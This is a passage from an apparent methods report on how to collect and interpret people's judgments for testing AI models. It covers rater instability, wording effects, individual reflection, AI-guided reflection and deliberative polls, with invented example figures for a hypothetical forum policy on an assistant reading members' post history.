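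The split depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They called a case a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk fell into that category. Because they classified only inconsistent ratings, the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are. Their broader counts don't settle this either, since about 20% of similar pairs in PRISM received conflicting scores in the main analysis, but about 55% did in a much larger pool of pairs.

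### How often people change their answers

Repeating the same question on purpose gives a cleaner measure. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they stood to gain and how long they had been waiting. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients sometimes swapping sides and the features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

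For each repeated pair, the researchers measured stability as the percentage of times a person made their more frequent choice. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and the lowest possible value is 50%.

| Study by Boerstler and colleagues | People analysed | Stability on the three uncontroversial pairs | Stability on the three pairs meant to be controversial |
|---|---|---|---|
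| One | 19 | 99.0%, 99.5%, 99.0% | 95.3%, 93.9%, 89.7% |
| Two | 52 | 99.0%, 99.6%, 99.4% | 85.8%, 86.4%, 87.9% |

In Study One, only the pair with 89.7% stability really divided people. Across both studies, four pairs did, and on those pairs participants went against their usual choice 10–14% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives 10–18%. Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

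These percentages understate how often two surveys would disagree. If someone chose patient A eight times out of ten, two of her answers picked at random would differ 36% of the time. By the same reasoning, for a pair with 86% average stability, a person's answers would differ between two occasions roughly 14–24% of the time, depending on whether a few people waver a lot or many waver a little. Later calculations of the best score a model could reach depend on this test-retest figure.

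Close calls seem to explain the changes better than haste does. On the controversial pairs in Study Two, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. The researchers also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, used the weights to score the patients, and found that people changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close. Some of them may have been indifferent, in which case choosing A one day and B the next is consistent with what they think.

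The samples were small, but a larger study found much the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions of similar kidney decisions. On average, people went against their usual choice in 6–20% of their answers to a repeated pair, and did so less often when nearly every feature favoured one patient. The analysis excluded another 1,006 people who dropped out too early or failed attention checks, so the figures for a general population could be different.

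Keswani and colleagues also found that some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were bored. Other participants' decisions changed without any clear pattern. Models trained on people's answers were less accurate for participants whose decisions were unstable, and the errors for these participants grew over time. The study does not settle whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier answer, the later one or neither. The choice is easier when moderators want to forecast complaints, because they should then use the answers given closest to the launch.

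It is unclear how closely decisions about kidneys resemble decisions about a forum. None of the participants needed a kidney or had to live with the result. Members who have thought about their privacy for years may answer more consistently, while those who have never heard of post history may change their answers more often. This uncertainty is a good reason for the moderators to measure stability on their own questions instead of relying on a percentage from kidney decisions.

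### Removing inconsistent raters

One way to handle unstable answers is to drop the people who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer various prompts. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of the prompts.

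Their measure of inconsistency is unusual, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. With the help of three language models, the researchers first sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They then looked at how widely one person's ratings varied within a theme, and compared this with random sets of the same person's ratings:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme ÷ average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings

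A ratio well below 1 means the person rates prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts in general. A ratio near 1 means their ratings vary about as much within a theme as across all prompts. The researchers read low ratios as a sign of real preferences and high ones as a warning of non-attitudes, constructed preferences or misunderstandings.

To see how much this matters, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as "harmful". Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing from only the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing from only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The paper doesn't explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts. It would also help to know how many verdicts change after removing a random half of the raters, since some must be close enough that any change of raters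 could flip them.

The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the verdicts more permissive, rather than averaging out as harmless noise.

Some raters may also have high inconsistency ratios because they judge case by case. Suppose two forum members rate five uses of private data. One finds all five unacceptable, and the other accepts only the three that members have agreed to. The second member's ratings vary far more within the theme, so her inconsistency ratio may well be higher, even though she might give the same five answers next month. Someone who judges case by case will probably also find more cases harmless than someone who condemns a whole theme. The filter could therefore remove a real, more permissive minority, and the remaining ratings could be mistaken for cleaner data.

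The researchers found that age, gender, politics and other traits hardly predict how inconsistent a person is. The filter is therefore less likely to remove a whole demographic group, but it could still remove people who share an outlook. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may discard valid answers along with noise, and that nobody has yet shown that it improves the models trained on the data.

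A filter based on repeated items would be fairer to the member who judges case by case, because it would remove only people who contradict themselves. It would still exclude some ambivalent members, who are also part of the community, because many changed ratings come from close calls. If the moderators use a filter, they should publish the acceptance rates with and without it and check whether the members they removed lean one way.

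### Telling instability, wording effects and disagreement apart

From a one-off survey, the moderators learn only that 30% of members accept post history and 70% don't. Some of those answers may be random, some may depend on a phrase in the question, and the rest reflect real disagreement. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to ask for the same thing in different words. Their results show why researchers should look at individual changes as well as averages.

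| What both prompts ask about | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Raters whose two scores were more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find an app's weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The app and reactor prompts produced similar numbers of large individual differences. For the app, these almost cancelled out, so the choice of wording barely affected the average. For the reactor, most of the movement was in one direction, and the average fell by 15 points. A larger sample would not have fixed this, because new raters would respond to the wording in the same way. Some might have had good reason to, since the first reactor prompt mentions "ignoring alarms" and the second mentions maximising power output. Only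 one researcher decided that the two were equivalent.

Since PluriHarms has no exact repeats, it can't show how many raters would have changed their scores even if the wording had stayed the same. The forum's moderators can find out by asking 200 members about post history twice, two weeks apart. A randomly chosen half see the same wording both times. For the other half, "reads your old posts" becomes "looks through your old posts" the second time.

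| Group (all figures invented) | Accept at first | Switch to rejecting | Switch to accepting | Accept two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording, 100 members | 30 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| New wording, 100 members | 30 | 15 | 5 | 20 |

In the same-wording group, 12 members changed their answers but the acceptance rate did not change, as one would expect from random instability. If events on the forum had changed people's minds in the meantime, the rate would probably have moved. Acceptance fell 10 points in the group that saw the new wording. The wording is the likely cause, since the other group saw the old wording at the same time.

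The other 88 members of the same-wording group gave the same answer twice, 24 accepting and 64 rejecting, but not all of them have settled views. If the 12 who changed were answering as if by coin flip, about 12 others doing the same must have repeated their first answer by luck, 6 on each side. That leaves 18 members who really accept the feature and 58 who reject it, so acceptance among members with a view is 24%, not 30%. The random answers had pulled the rate towards 50%. The coin-flip assumption is a simplification, since many of those who wavered in the kidney studies still leaned one way. But the example shows that even purely random answers can distort a community's acceptance rate, and that asking more people once would not reveal the distortion.

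*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical method for splitting the variation in people's labels into parts that come from difficult items, lasting differences between raters, and the way particular raters relate to each other. In its case study, difficult items alone could not explain the disagreement, and much of it came from stable differences between people. A similar pattern on the forum would be evidence against treating the minority's answers as errors.

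Some disagreement comes from errors, however. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled whether one sentence follows from another in 500 items and explained their labels. They later reviewed their own and one another's explanations, which exposed mistakes that had looked like ordinary differences of opinion. People are less likely to be mistaken about what they approve of than about logic, but a member can easily overlook a condition such as "unless you switch this off".

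Members can also mean different things by the same word. One may call post history "acceptable" because she would use it, and another because he doesn't mind if others do. Both would give the same answer every time, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference. The moderators would have to ask some members what they meant. They should ask a separate small group, because explaining an answer may lead people to reconsider it, and then it is no longer a quick rating.

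## Collecting judgments after individual reflection

The moderators need reflected judgments to test an assistant that advises members on their own settings. The usual procedure is to record a member's first answer, help her reflect, and then ask the same question again in private.

Answering once before reflecting may affect members' second answers, because some people repeat an answer to look consistent. To check for this, the moderators can ask a random group of members only once, after they have reflected. If this group's answers resemble the others' second answers, the first question had little effect on them.

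### More time

The simplest aid to reflection is a delay. A member who sleeps on the question may remember an old post she regrets, and a passing mood has time to fade. Nobody has told her what to think about, so the delay is unlikely to push her toward a particular answer. But the moderators can't tell whether she thought about the question at all, and a data leak in the news that week could change her answer. Members who return for the second survey probably also care more than those who don't.

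Psychologists have studied how extra time to think affects moral judgments, mostly with dilemmas in which someone can save several people by killing one. According to the influential dual-process model, people intuitively refuse to kill and must reason to reach the utilitarian answer of saving the greater number.

Bago and De Neys tested this model in four studies, published as *The intuitive greater good* (2019). Participants answered each dilemma twice, first under a deadline while a second task took up some of their attention, then immediately afterwards with no deadline or second task. *Adieu Bias*, a study of reasoning problems among French speakers, describes a typical second task for this two-response format. Participants briefly see a 3 × 3 grid containing four dots, answer the problem (within three seconds, for one type of problem), and then pick the grid they saw from a set of four.

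If the dual-process model were right, most people who ended up with the utilitarian answer would have started with the other one. The lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* quote the main finding that such corrections were "the exception rather than the rule". In the vast majority of cases, people whose second answer was utilitarian had already given it under pressure. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys drew a similar conclusion from seven studies of economic games in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*.

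This is some evidence that a quick moral rating often matches the answer the same person would give a little later. It is weaker evidence about the answer they would give after a day's thought, because participants answered the second time straight after the first and learned nothing new in between. The finding also leaves out people who started with the utilitarian answer and then abandoned it.

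Some people do seem to move that way. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022) had 119 female Japanese undergraduates judge a dilemma first intuitively, then after deliberating, and then after a group discussion. The share of utilitarian answers fell from 52.9% to 43.7% and then to 37.0%. These percentages match 63, 52 and 44 of 119 students, so the same students apparently answered all three times. Random wavering tends to pull a share towards 50%, so it can't easily explain the fall.

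Other experiments differ on the direction of the change. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* lists studies in which time pressure made utilitarian answers less common, made them more common, or had no effect. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög and colleagues, 2016) found no effect of either time pressure or mental load. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, mental load made utilitarian choices more common in dilemmas about acting but made no difference in dilemmas about failing to act. The moderators therefore have to collect both quick and reflected ratings, because they can't turn one into the other by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

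### Information and similar cases

Balanced information gives members facts they could not have worked out alone, such as who can read the data and how long the forum keeps it. But a briefing with three arguments on each side can still be lopsided if the three strongest are all on one side.

More information also helps only if a lack of information is the problem. Members may give different ratings because the question is unclear to each of them, or because each is sure of her view and they disagree. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, developed a way to tell these situations apart. Instead of a single rating, each participant marks a range of ratings that she would find acceptable. Wide ranges mean that an item is ambiguous, whereas narrow ranges in different places mean that people disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1:

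ambiguity of an item = average width of the participants' ranges

A's agreement with B = (overlap of the two ranges ÷ width of A's range) − width of B's range

The subtraction allows for the overlap expected if B's range were placed at random. Suppose A accepts ratings from 0.2 to 0.4 and B accepts 0.3 to 0.7. Their ranges overlap by 0.1, half of A's range, and B's range is 0.4 wide. A's agreement with B is therefore 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, slightly better than chance. To get an item's disagreement score, Chen and Zhang add up each person's agreement with all the others, average these sums, and reverse the sign.

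They tried this by having crowd workers rate 50 pairs of words for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for toxicity. In each task, one group of 25 workers saw only the items. A second group of 25 also saw context, either a sentence using each word or the comment that the writer was replying to. A third group read guidelines that other workers had written after discussing items they disagreed on. The third group did not discuss anything, so its ratings were still individual judgments.

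The researchers then found that, among the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for words and 25.7% for comments. Among the tenth with the most disagreement, guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for words and 11.2% for comments. Each tenth contains only five of 50 items, and items selected for extreme scores usually score less extremely the next time. But that effect would have lowered scores equally under both remedies, and only the matching remedy (context for ambiguity, guidelines for disagreement) produced a statistically significant reduction.

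Applying a remedy to every item worked less well. Context reduced average ambiguity but raised average disagreement by 2.06% for words and 3.54% for comments, although neither increase was significant by the researchers' standard. Chen and Zhang suggest that the added context may have exposed new disagreements about what counts as toxic. In a simulation, giving context to the most ambiguous items and guidelines to those with the most disagreement lowered both average ambiguity and average disagreement, but again not significantly.

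For a forum, it is safer to clarify the question with context, such as the fact that only the assistant can read members' old posts, than to tell members how to answer it. A guideline such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic" does the latter. This is useful when a company needs consistent labels, but a model tested on such ratings is partly predicting whether people follow the guideline. If members disagree about post history, the moderators need to know that, so they should not write a rule that hides the disagreement.

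Chen and Zhang's participants also compared each item with similar cases. They moved a slider along a row of examples until the one on the right was definitely more toxic, say, than the item they were rating. Comparisons like this give people a shared sense of the scale and can help a member notice that she is treating two similar features differently. But the choice of examples can affect the ratings. Post history may look more intrusive next to an ordinary search box than next to an assistant that reports members to a moderator. The moderators could test for this by giving randomly chosen groups different examples and comparing their ratings.

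### Written reasons

When a member writes down her reasons, she has to state what her answer is based on, and the moderators have a record of it. But she may only collect arguments for what she already thinks. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that links this habit to the purpose of reasoning. According to one theory, people reason mainly to defend their views to others, so someone who reasons alone has nobody to correct her.

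The wording of the instruction may help. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Fernbach and others in which people took less extreme positions after explaining step by step how a policy would work, but not after listing reasons for their position. The moderators could therefore ask "What happens, step by step, when the assistant reads an old post?" before asking why a member is for or against it.

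Writing may also favour some kinds of reasons over others. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) summarises experiments in which thinking about reasons made people more responsive to moral norms, such as the rule against killing, but no more responsive to consequences. Similarly, forum members may find it easier to write down "my posts are private" than a vague sense that the assistant would be more helpful.

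### One clause at a time

A policy usually contains several rules, and a member may like most of them but object to one. Asking about each rule separately shows which ones members object to. For a policy on post history, the moderators could ask whether the assistant may read old posts at all, whether it may read deleted ones, and whether members should have to switch the feature on.

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, asked about clauses in this way. In a collective dialogue, hundreds of people answer open questions online and vote on one another's answers. The researchers used these dialogues with the US public to write three policies for AI assistants, on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. About 1,000 people then evaluated each finished policy. They read background material and other participants' reasons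 for and against the policy but did not talk to each other, so their answers are closer to reflected than deliberated judgments.

Overall support was 75% for the medical policy, 78% for the vaccine policy and 81% for the wars and conflicts policy. Support for individual provisions varied widely. In the vaccine policy, 94% of participants supported always suggesting a medical professional, but only 64% supported offering a range of evidence when there is no medical consensus.

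Participants also said whether they supported the policy as a whole before and after evaluating its clauses, and support rose every time. Konya and colleagues regard this as basic evidence that taking part changed people's views. People may have found the policies more sensible once they had read them closely.

There are other explanations for the increase. Someone who has just approved ten reasonable clauses may feel obliged to approve the whole. People were also likely to approve the clauses, because the researchers had drafted them from statements that were popular across demographic groups and had selected 7–15 of the 30–40 candidates for each first draft. Konya and colleagues report no comparison group that answered the overall question twice without evaluating the clauses, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from reflection. The forum's moderators could add such a group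 with little effort, and could also include clauses that they expect members to dislike.

### Questions from an AI system

Unlike a fixed questionnaire, an AI system can respond to what a member has written. If she says that post history is "creepy", it can ask what she thinks would happen to her data, or how somebody who likes the feature might see it. The system may also influence her through what it asks about and what it leaves out.

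The study by Li and colleagues is especially useful here because it measured opinion at the start, after reflection and again after discussion. Its 1,173 US participants each considered one policy: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. They read a short neutral briefing before first rating their agreement from 1 to 7, so even this rating was not quite a quick judgment.

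For the next seven minutes, some participants chatted with an AI system about their views. Others answered three questions in writing about their own view, the limits of their knowledge, and how an opponent might reason. The rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again, discussed it by text for ten minutes in a group of three, and gave a final rating.

| What participants did for seven minutes | Changed their rating before the discussion | Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | Average shift before the discussion | Average shift from start to finish |
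|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatted with the AI system | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.42 points | 0.73 points |
| Wrote down their thoughts | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.30 points | 0.76 points |
| Watched an unrelated video | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.24 points | 0.79 points |

In effect, the researchers just asked the video group again, and 17.4% of its members still changed their rating. Without this group, the researchers might have concluded that the AI system changed the minds of 30% of participants, when it increased the share who changed their rating by about 13 percentage points. Writing increased that share by less than 6 points.

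The discussion then moved the video group by 0.70 points on average and the AI group by 0.55. By the end, all three groups had moved about equally far from where they started. Li and colleagues think that the AI conversation brought forward some of the change that discussion would have caused anyway. That is plausible, but the 0.70 points must include some random change, and no group gave a third rating without discussion to show how much. The shifts at the two stages also add up to more than the total shift, so some people must have moved one way after reflecting and at least part of the way back after talking to others.

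Before the discussion, people who had written alone held slightly more extreme opinions than the video group, by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (as strong as possible). This fits the worry about people who reason alone, but the evidence is weak because the researchers made 18 such comparisons at that stage without correcting for their number. The writers also rated their understanding of the policy 0.30 points lower than the video group did. The lower ratings came from people who had written that they didn't know enough, so they may reflect a more honest view of their knowledge.

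The AI group reported understanding their opponents' reasons better than the other two groups did. The language model that rated the transcripts also gave the AI group's later discussions higher scores for quality.

### Whether the aid steers the answer

If a briefing or chatbot pushes members towards one answer, a model that predicts their reflected judgments is predicting the effect of the push. This objection applies to every aid to reflection, but it is most serious for AI systems, because they can adapt to each person in conversations that nobody else sees.

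To keep the system from steering participants, Li and colleagues instructed it not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise a participant's position, or try to make anyone less extreme. Most participants agreed that it had stayed neutral, but people may not notice a subtle push. The system could have given one, because it had each participant's first rating and could bring up a consideration on the other side. It also encouraged people who asked about facts to look them up, and more people in the AI group than in the others said they had sought outside information. Some of the changes may therefore have come from what they read elsewhere.

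As evidence against steering, Li and colleagues point out that total opinion change was no larger in the AI group. This is only partly reassuring, because two groups can move equally far in opposite directions. The direction of change from start to finish also didn't differ between the groups, which is stronger evidence, but by the finish everyone had been through a discussion that could have hidden an earlier push. The researchers warn that even a carefully designed neutral system could steer people unintentionally, and they call for open prompts and further audits.

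The moderators can test for steering in three ways. They can ask a control group again without any aid, as Li and colleagues did. They can give randomly chosen groups opposing versions of the briefing, such as one written by a data-protection lawyer and one by the assistant's developers. And they can ask everyone again some weeks later, when the immediate effect has had time to fade. Suppose they do all of this with 200 members in each group.

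| Group (all figures invented) | Accept post history at first | Accept after reflection | Accept two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked again without a briefing | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Lawyer's briefing | 30% | 36% | 34% |
| Developers' briefing | 30% | 48% | 37% |

Asking again makes almost no difference to the acceptance rate. Both briefings raise it, but the rates are 12 points apart immediately afterwards, so much of the developers' apparent success depends on how they presented the feature. Two weeks later the gap is only 3 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. If the moderators had averaged the two rates on the day, they would have reported 42% acceptance. The later answers suggest that about 34–37% is a better estimate of what members think after hearing about the feature from either side.

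An AI system also needs opposed versions. The moderators could tell one version to ask about privacy first and another to ask about convenience first, or run the same instructions on models from different companies. The later retest matters just as much, because Li and colleagues' whole session took about half an hour and can't show whether the changed opinions lasted until the next day.

### When a changed answer is a better one

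A member may change her answer because she has learned who can read her posts. She may also change it because she is tired, wants to please the moderators, or has talked herself into a position. The change looks the same in each case, so Li and colleagues do not treat opinion change as good or bad in itself. The moderators need evidence beyond the change to claim that reflected judgments are better than first answers.

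Stability is one kind of evidence. If members who have reflected give the same answer a month later more often than members who gave only a quick rating, reflection has probably helped them settle on a view. But stability isn't enough, because people can also hold on to a view that somebody talked them into. Li and colleagues cite research in which conversations with an AI system durably changed beliefs about conspiracy theories. Those changes were for the better, but we couldn't tell that just from the fact that they lasted.

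Another useful sign is that members' answers stay the same when a question is reworded. The moderators can repeat their earlier wording test ("reads" or "looks through") with members who have reflected and see whether acceptance still falls by 10 points. Members should still change their answers when a new wording changes the facts, for example by making the posts visible to advertisers.

A member's own later endorsement is the most direct evidence that the assistant's advice is right for her. Some weeks after the survey, the moderators could show her both her quick and reflected answers, with the reasons she gave for each, and ask which one the assistant should act on, without saying which came first. If most members whose answers changed choose the reflected one, the moderators have a good reason to prefer it as the target for personal advice. However, members may recognise their latest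 answer and stand by it out of habit, and a briefing that steered them during the survey may still be influencing them. The moderators could instead let members use the setting they chose for a month and then see who changes it back, which would be harder to distort.

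## Collecting positions from deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and juries

The moderators want one policy on post history for the whole forum, so they need to know what a cross-section of members would accept after listening to each other. A deliberative poll gives them individual answers from before and after the discussion. An assembly or jury gives them a single recommendation or verdict, which needs more work before they can score a model on it.

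### Running a deliberative poll

The moderators first send a short survey on post history to a random sample of 2,000 members. They mention the weekend of discussion only afterwards, so that they can compare the answers of members who accept the invitation with those of members who decline. Suppose 400 are willing to come. The moderators choose 200 of them by lot to attend, and ask the other 200, the control group, only to fill in the survey again later. It is best to draw both groups from the willing, because people who would give up a weekend to talk about privacy probably differ from people who wouldn't.

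Before a deliberative poll, participants read a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal, and the organisers assign them to small groups at random. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, analyses a large example, America in One Room, which brought together more than 500 registered US voters to discuss five national issues over a long weekend. According to Political Science Now's *Partisan Polarization Is Alive and Well, but Is It Insurmountable?*, participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after discussing the issues and questioning experts, and stayed in the same small group all weekend, even at meals.

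The forum could also hold its poll online. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford University platform on which groups of typically 5 to 12 people talk without a human moderator. Software queues speakers, gives each up to 45 seconds, and lets the group vote to move to the next topic.

Democracy Journal points out that participants in a deliberative poll don't vote at the end, because no political authority is waiting for their decision. The forum's moderators are waiting for a decision, but they should still collect the final answers in private, so that a member who has gone along with her group all weekend can disagree with it. The second survey should repeat the wording of the first, since a small change, such as replacing "reads" with "looks through", could shift answers by itself. It also helps to ask about a behaviour that nobody discussed. If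 opinions on that behaviour move as much as opinions on post history, the discussion of post history is unlikely to have caused the shift.

### Why the control group matters

Goyal and colleagues studied two deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta. The 2022 Community Forum, on bullying and harassment in virtual spaces, had 6,342 participants from 32 countries and a control group of 6,101. The 2023 forum, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants from four countries and a control group of 1,094. The control groups answered both surveys but received no briefing and did not take part in discussions.

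The researchers wanted to know whether deliberation changes who supports a proposal more than whom. An average can't show this. Suppose three forum members rate post history 2, 5 and 8 before a discussion, and 7, 5 and 3 afterwards. The average is 5 both times, although the strongest critic is now the strongest supporter. To detect such changes, the researchers took every possible pair of people and checked whether the one with the higher rating in the first survey still had the higher rating in the second. This gives a measure called Kendall's rank correlation:

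rank correlation = (pairs in the same order both times − pairs that switched order) ÷ all pairs

It is 1 if nobody overtakes anybody, and −1 in the example of the three members. If the second answers had nothing to do with the first, it would be about 0. (To break ties, the researchers added a tiny random amount to each person's ratings, using the same amount in both surveys.)

| Median across questions, or share of questions | 2022 participants | 2022 controls | 2023 participants | 2023 controls |
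|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the two surveys | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pull towards the middle | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |
| Questions on which opinions became more spread out | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

The rank correlation was lower among participants than among controls on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 (97%) and on 41 of the 44 in 2023 (93%). A difference this consistent is very unlikely to be due to chance.

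The effect of deliberation is also small, at two or three more reordered pairs in every hundred. A rank correlation of 0.248 means that about 38% of pairs switched order among people who deliberated, while 0.296 means that about 35% switched in the control group, who only answered the same survey twice. The figures for 2023 work out at 34% and 31%. Without a control group, the 38% could have been mistaken for a large effect of deliberation.

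The result is similar for the pull towards the middle, which measures how strongly people who started with high ratings tended to lower them and people who started with low ratings tended to raise them. It would be about 0.71 if everyone answered both surveys completely at random. It was 0.591 for people who took part in the discussion and 0.582 for the controls, so it does not show that discussion softens extreme views.

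Asking people twice made their opinions slightly more alike on almost every question. But in 2022, discussion made participants' opinions more spread out on 28 of 71 questions.

Goyal and colleagues see the extra reordering as a sign that people reconsidered their positions rather than just drifting towards the average. That may be right, but more careless answers in the second survey, perhaps from tiredness, would also have lowered the rank correlation and increased the pull towards the middle. A third survey some weeks later could help settle this, because if participants had really rethought their positions, their new order should mostly hold.

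The rank correlations also leave out everyone who chose "no opinion" in either survey. In 2022, the share of such answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants, but only from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls. Some participants therefore seem to have formed an opinion during the event, and the correlations omit them. These participants are part of the community whose acceptance the model has to predict, so the forum's moderators should report how they answered.

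### How far opinions move

Researchers have compared first and second answers across 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants, most of them in the United States and Britain. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average opinion on an issue moved by about 9 points, while individual participants' opinions moved by about 20. The average moved less because many individual changes cancel out. A model that predicts the average after discussion therefore has a smaller change to predict than one that predicts each participant's answers. Both figures include the random changes that a control group would have shown.

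A second America in One Room, held online in 2021, brought together 962 people in 104 small groups to discuss climate and energy, while a control group of 661 answered only the surveys. On 22 of the 27 questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, participants' opinions changed by a significantly different amount from the control group's. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants. Most Republicans, however, remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and natural gas.

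A model can't add 20 points to every opinion to account for discussion, because opinions on other subjects may change much less and some members' opinions will change more than others'. Studies that Lindell reviews suggest, for instance, that people who know less about an issue change their opinions more.

### Separating the briefing from the discussion

Participants in the Meta forums read a briefing, heard experts and talked to each other, while the controls did none of this, so the comparison shows only the combined effect. The moderators need to know how much of that effect came from the briefing, because sending a briefing to every member costs almost nothing, whereas a weekend of discussion is expensive. If the briefing produced most of the effect, they could collect reflected judgments instead of deliberated ones.

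Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) separated the two in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, an experiment inside a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed two local issues, airport expansion and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. Half discussed the airport first, and half discussed revenue sharing first. They were surveyed between the two discussions, so people who had already discussed an issue could be compared with people who had not, although everyone had been preparing for the same event. Discussion had only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, which was already a prominent local controversy, and a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which was not. Sandefur and colleagues (2022) also ran an experiment that separates the components of deliberation.

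The study by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because all the participants had read the briefing before giving a first rating and many still changed their opinions after the discussion.

The forum could separate the effects by adding a group that receives only the briefing.

| Group (all figures invented) | Accept post history at first | Accept in the second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the survey twice | 30% | 31% |
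| Also reads the briefing | 30% | 37% |
| Also attends the weekend | 30% | 60% |

The briefing adds 6 points here, and the weekend adds another 23. A model trained to predict the effect of reading a page of arguments would badly underestimate what members accept after the weekend.

A one-sided briefing can be hard to detect. If the moderators compared only the first and last rows of the table, they could not tell a good discussion from a slanted briefing, because both would produce a shift that the control group lacks. Movement in the same direction by nearly everyone does not prove bias either. At the 2021 America in One Room, almost all the changes were towards doing more about climate change. A critic could blame the briefing, although the organisers included pros and cons for every proposal and balanced the expert panels. A defender could answer that the facts about climate change favour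 one side, so people who learn them should be expected to move that way.

The moderators can ask both supporters and opponents of post history to approve the briefing. They can also repeat their earlier test with the lawyer's and the developers' briefings, this time on different discussion groups. If acceptance ends at 60% with both versions, the weekend probably gave members enough chance to correct a slant. If it ends at 70% with one version and 45% with the other, the moderators should report both figures and not score a model as if one correct answer lay between them.

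### Whether discussion makes groups more extreme

Sunstein, a legal scholar, has long warned that discussion among like-minded people pushes them further in the direction they already leaned, an effect researchers call group polarisation. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie tested this with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, each discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, which widened the gap between the two cities' groups. Opinions within each group also grew more alike.

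The data from the 21 deliberative polls, which cover 372 small groups and 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, suggest that this does not happen in every discussion. If it did, a deliberated judgment would mainly be an exaggerated version of what the group thought at the start. The group's average opinion moved towards the nearer end of the scale in only 45% of cases, and the mean shift was slightly towards the middle. Opinions within a group became more alike in about 60% of cases, but usually by very little. Groups moved towards the starting opinions of their male, better-educated or richer members slightly less than half the time, which is some evidence that these members did not dominate.

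These findings don't contradict the Colorado experiment, because deliberative polls set up their groups differently. They mix people at random, give them balanced material and provide moderators. Any of these features might prevent polarisation, but comparing events that differ in so many ways can't show which feature does. Evidence from other settings is no clearer. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers in which roughly as many reported that deliberation increased polarisation as reported that it reduced it.

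The forum's moderators should therefore assign members to groups at random rather than letting them sign up with friends. Like-minded groups can be useful, however, if they are only a first stage. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a committee of residents in the Swiss city of Winterthur that decides which cultural projects to fund. Its organisers first grouped people with similar votes, so that projects with few supporters were properly discussed, and then mixed the groups. On the forum, members who have been through a crisis could discuss crisis alerts among themselves before having to explain their fears to everyone else.

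### Persuasion or pressure

People can also change their answers because they give in to pressure from the group. A member's answer in a show of hands is the same whether she dropped her objection because she learned that only the assistant can read her posts or because nine others kept looking at her.

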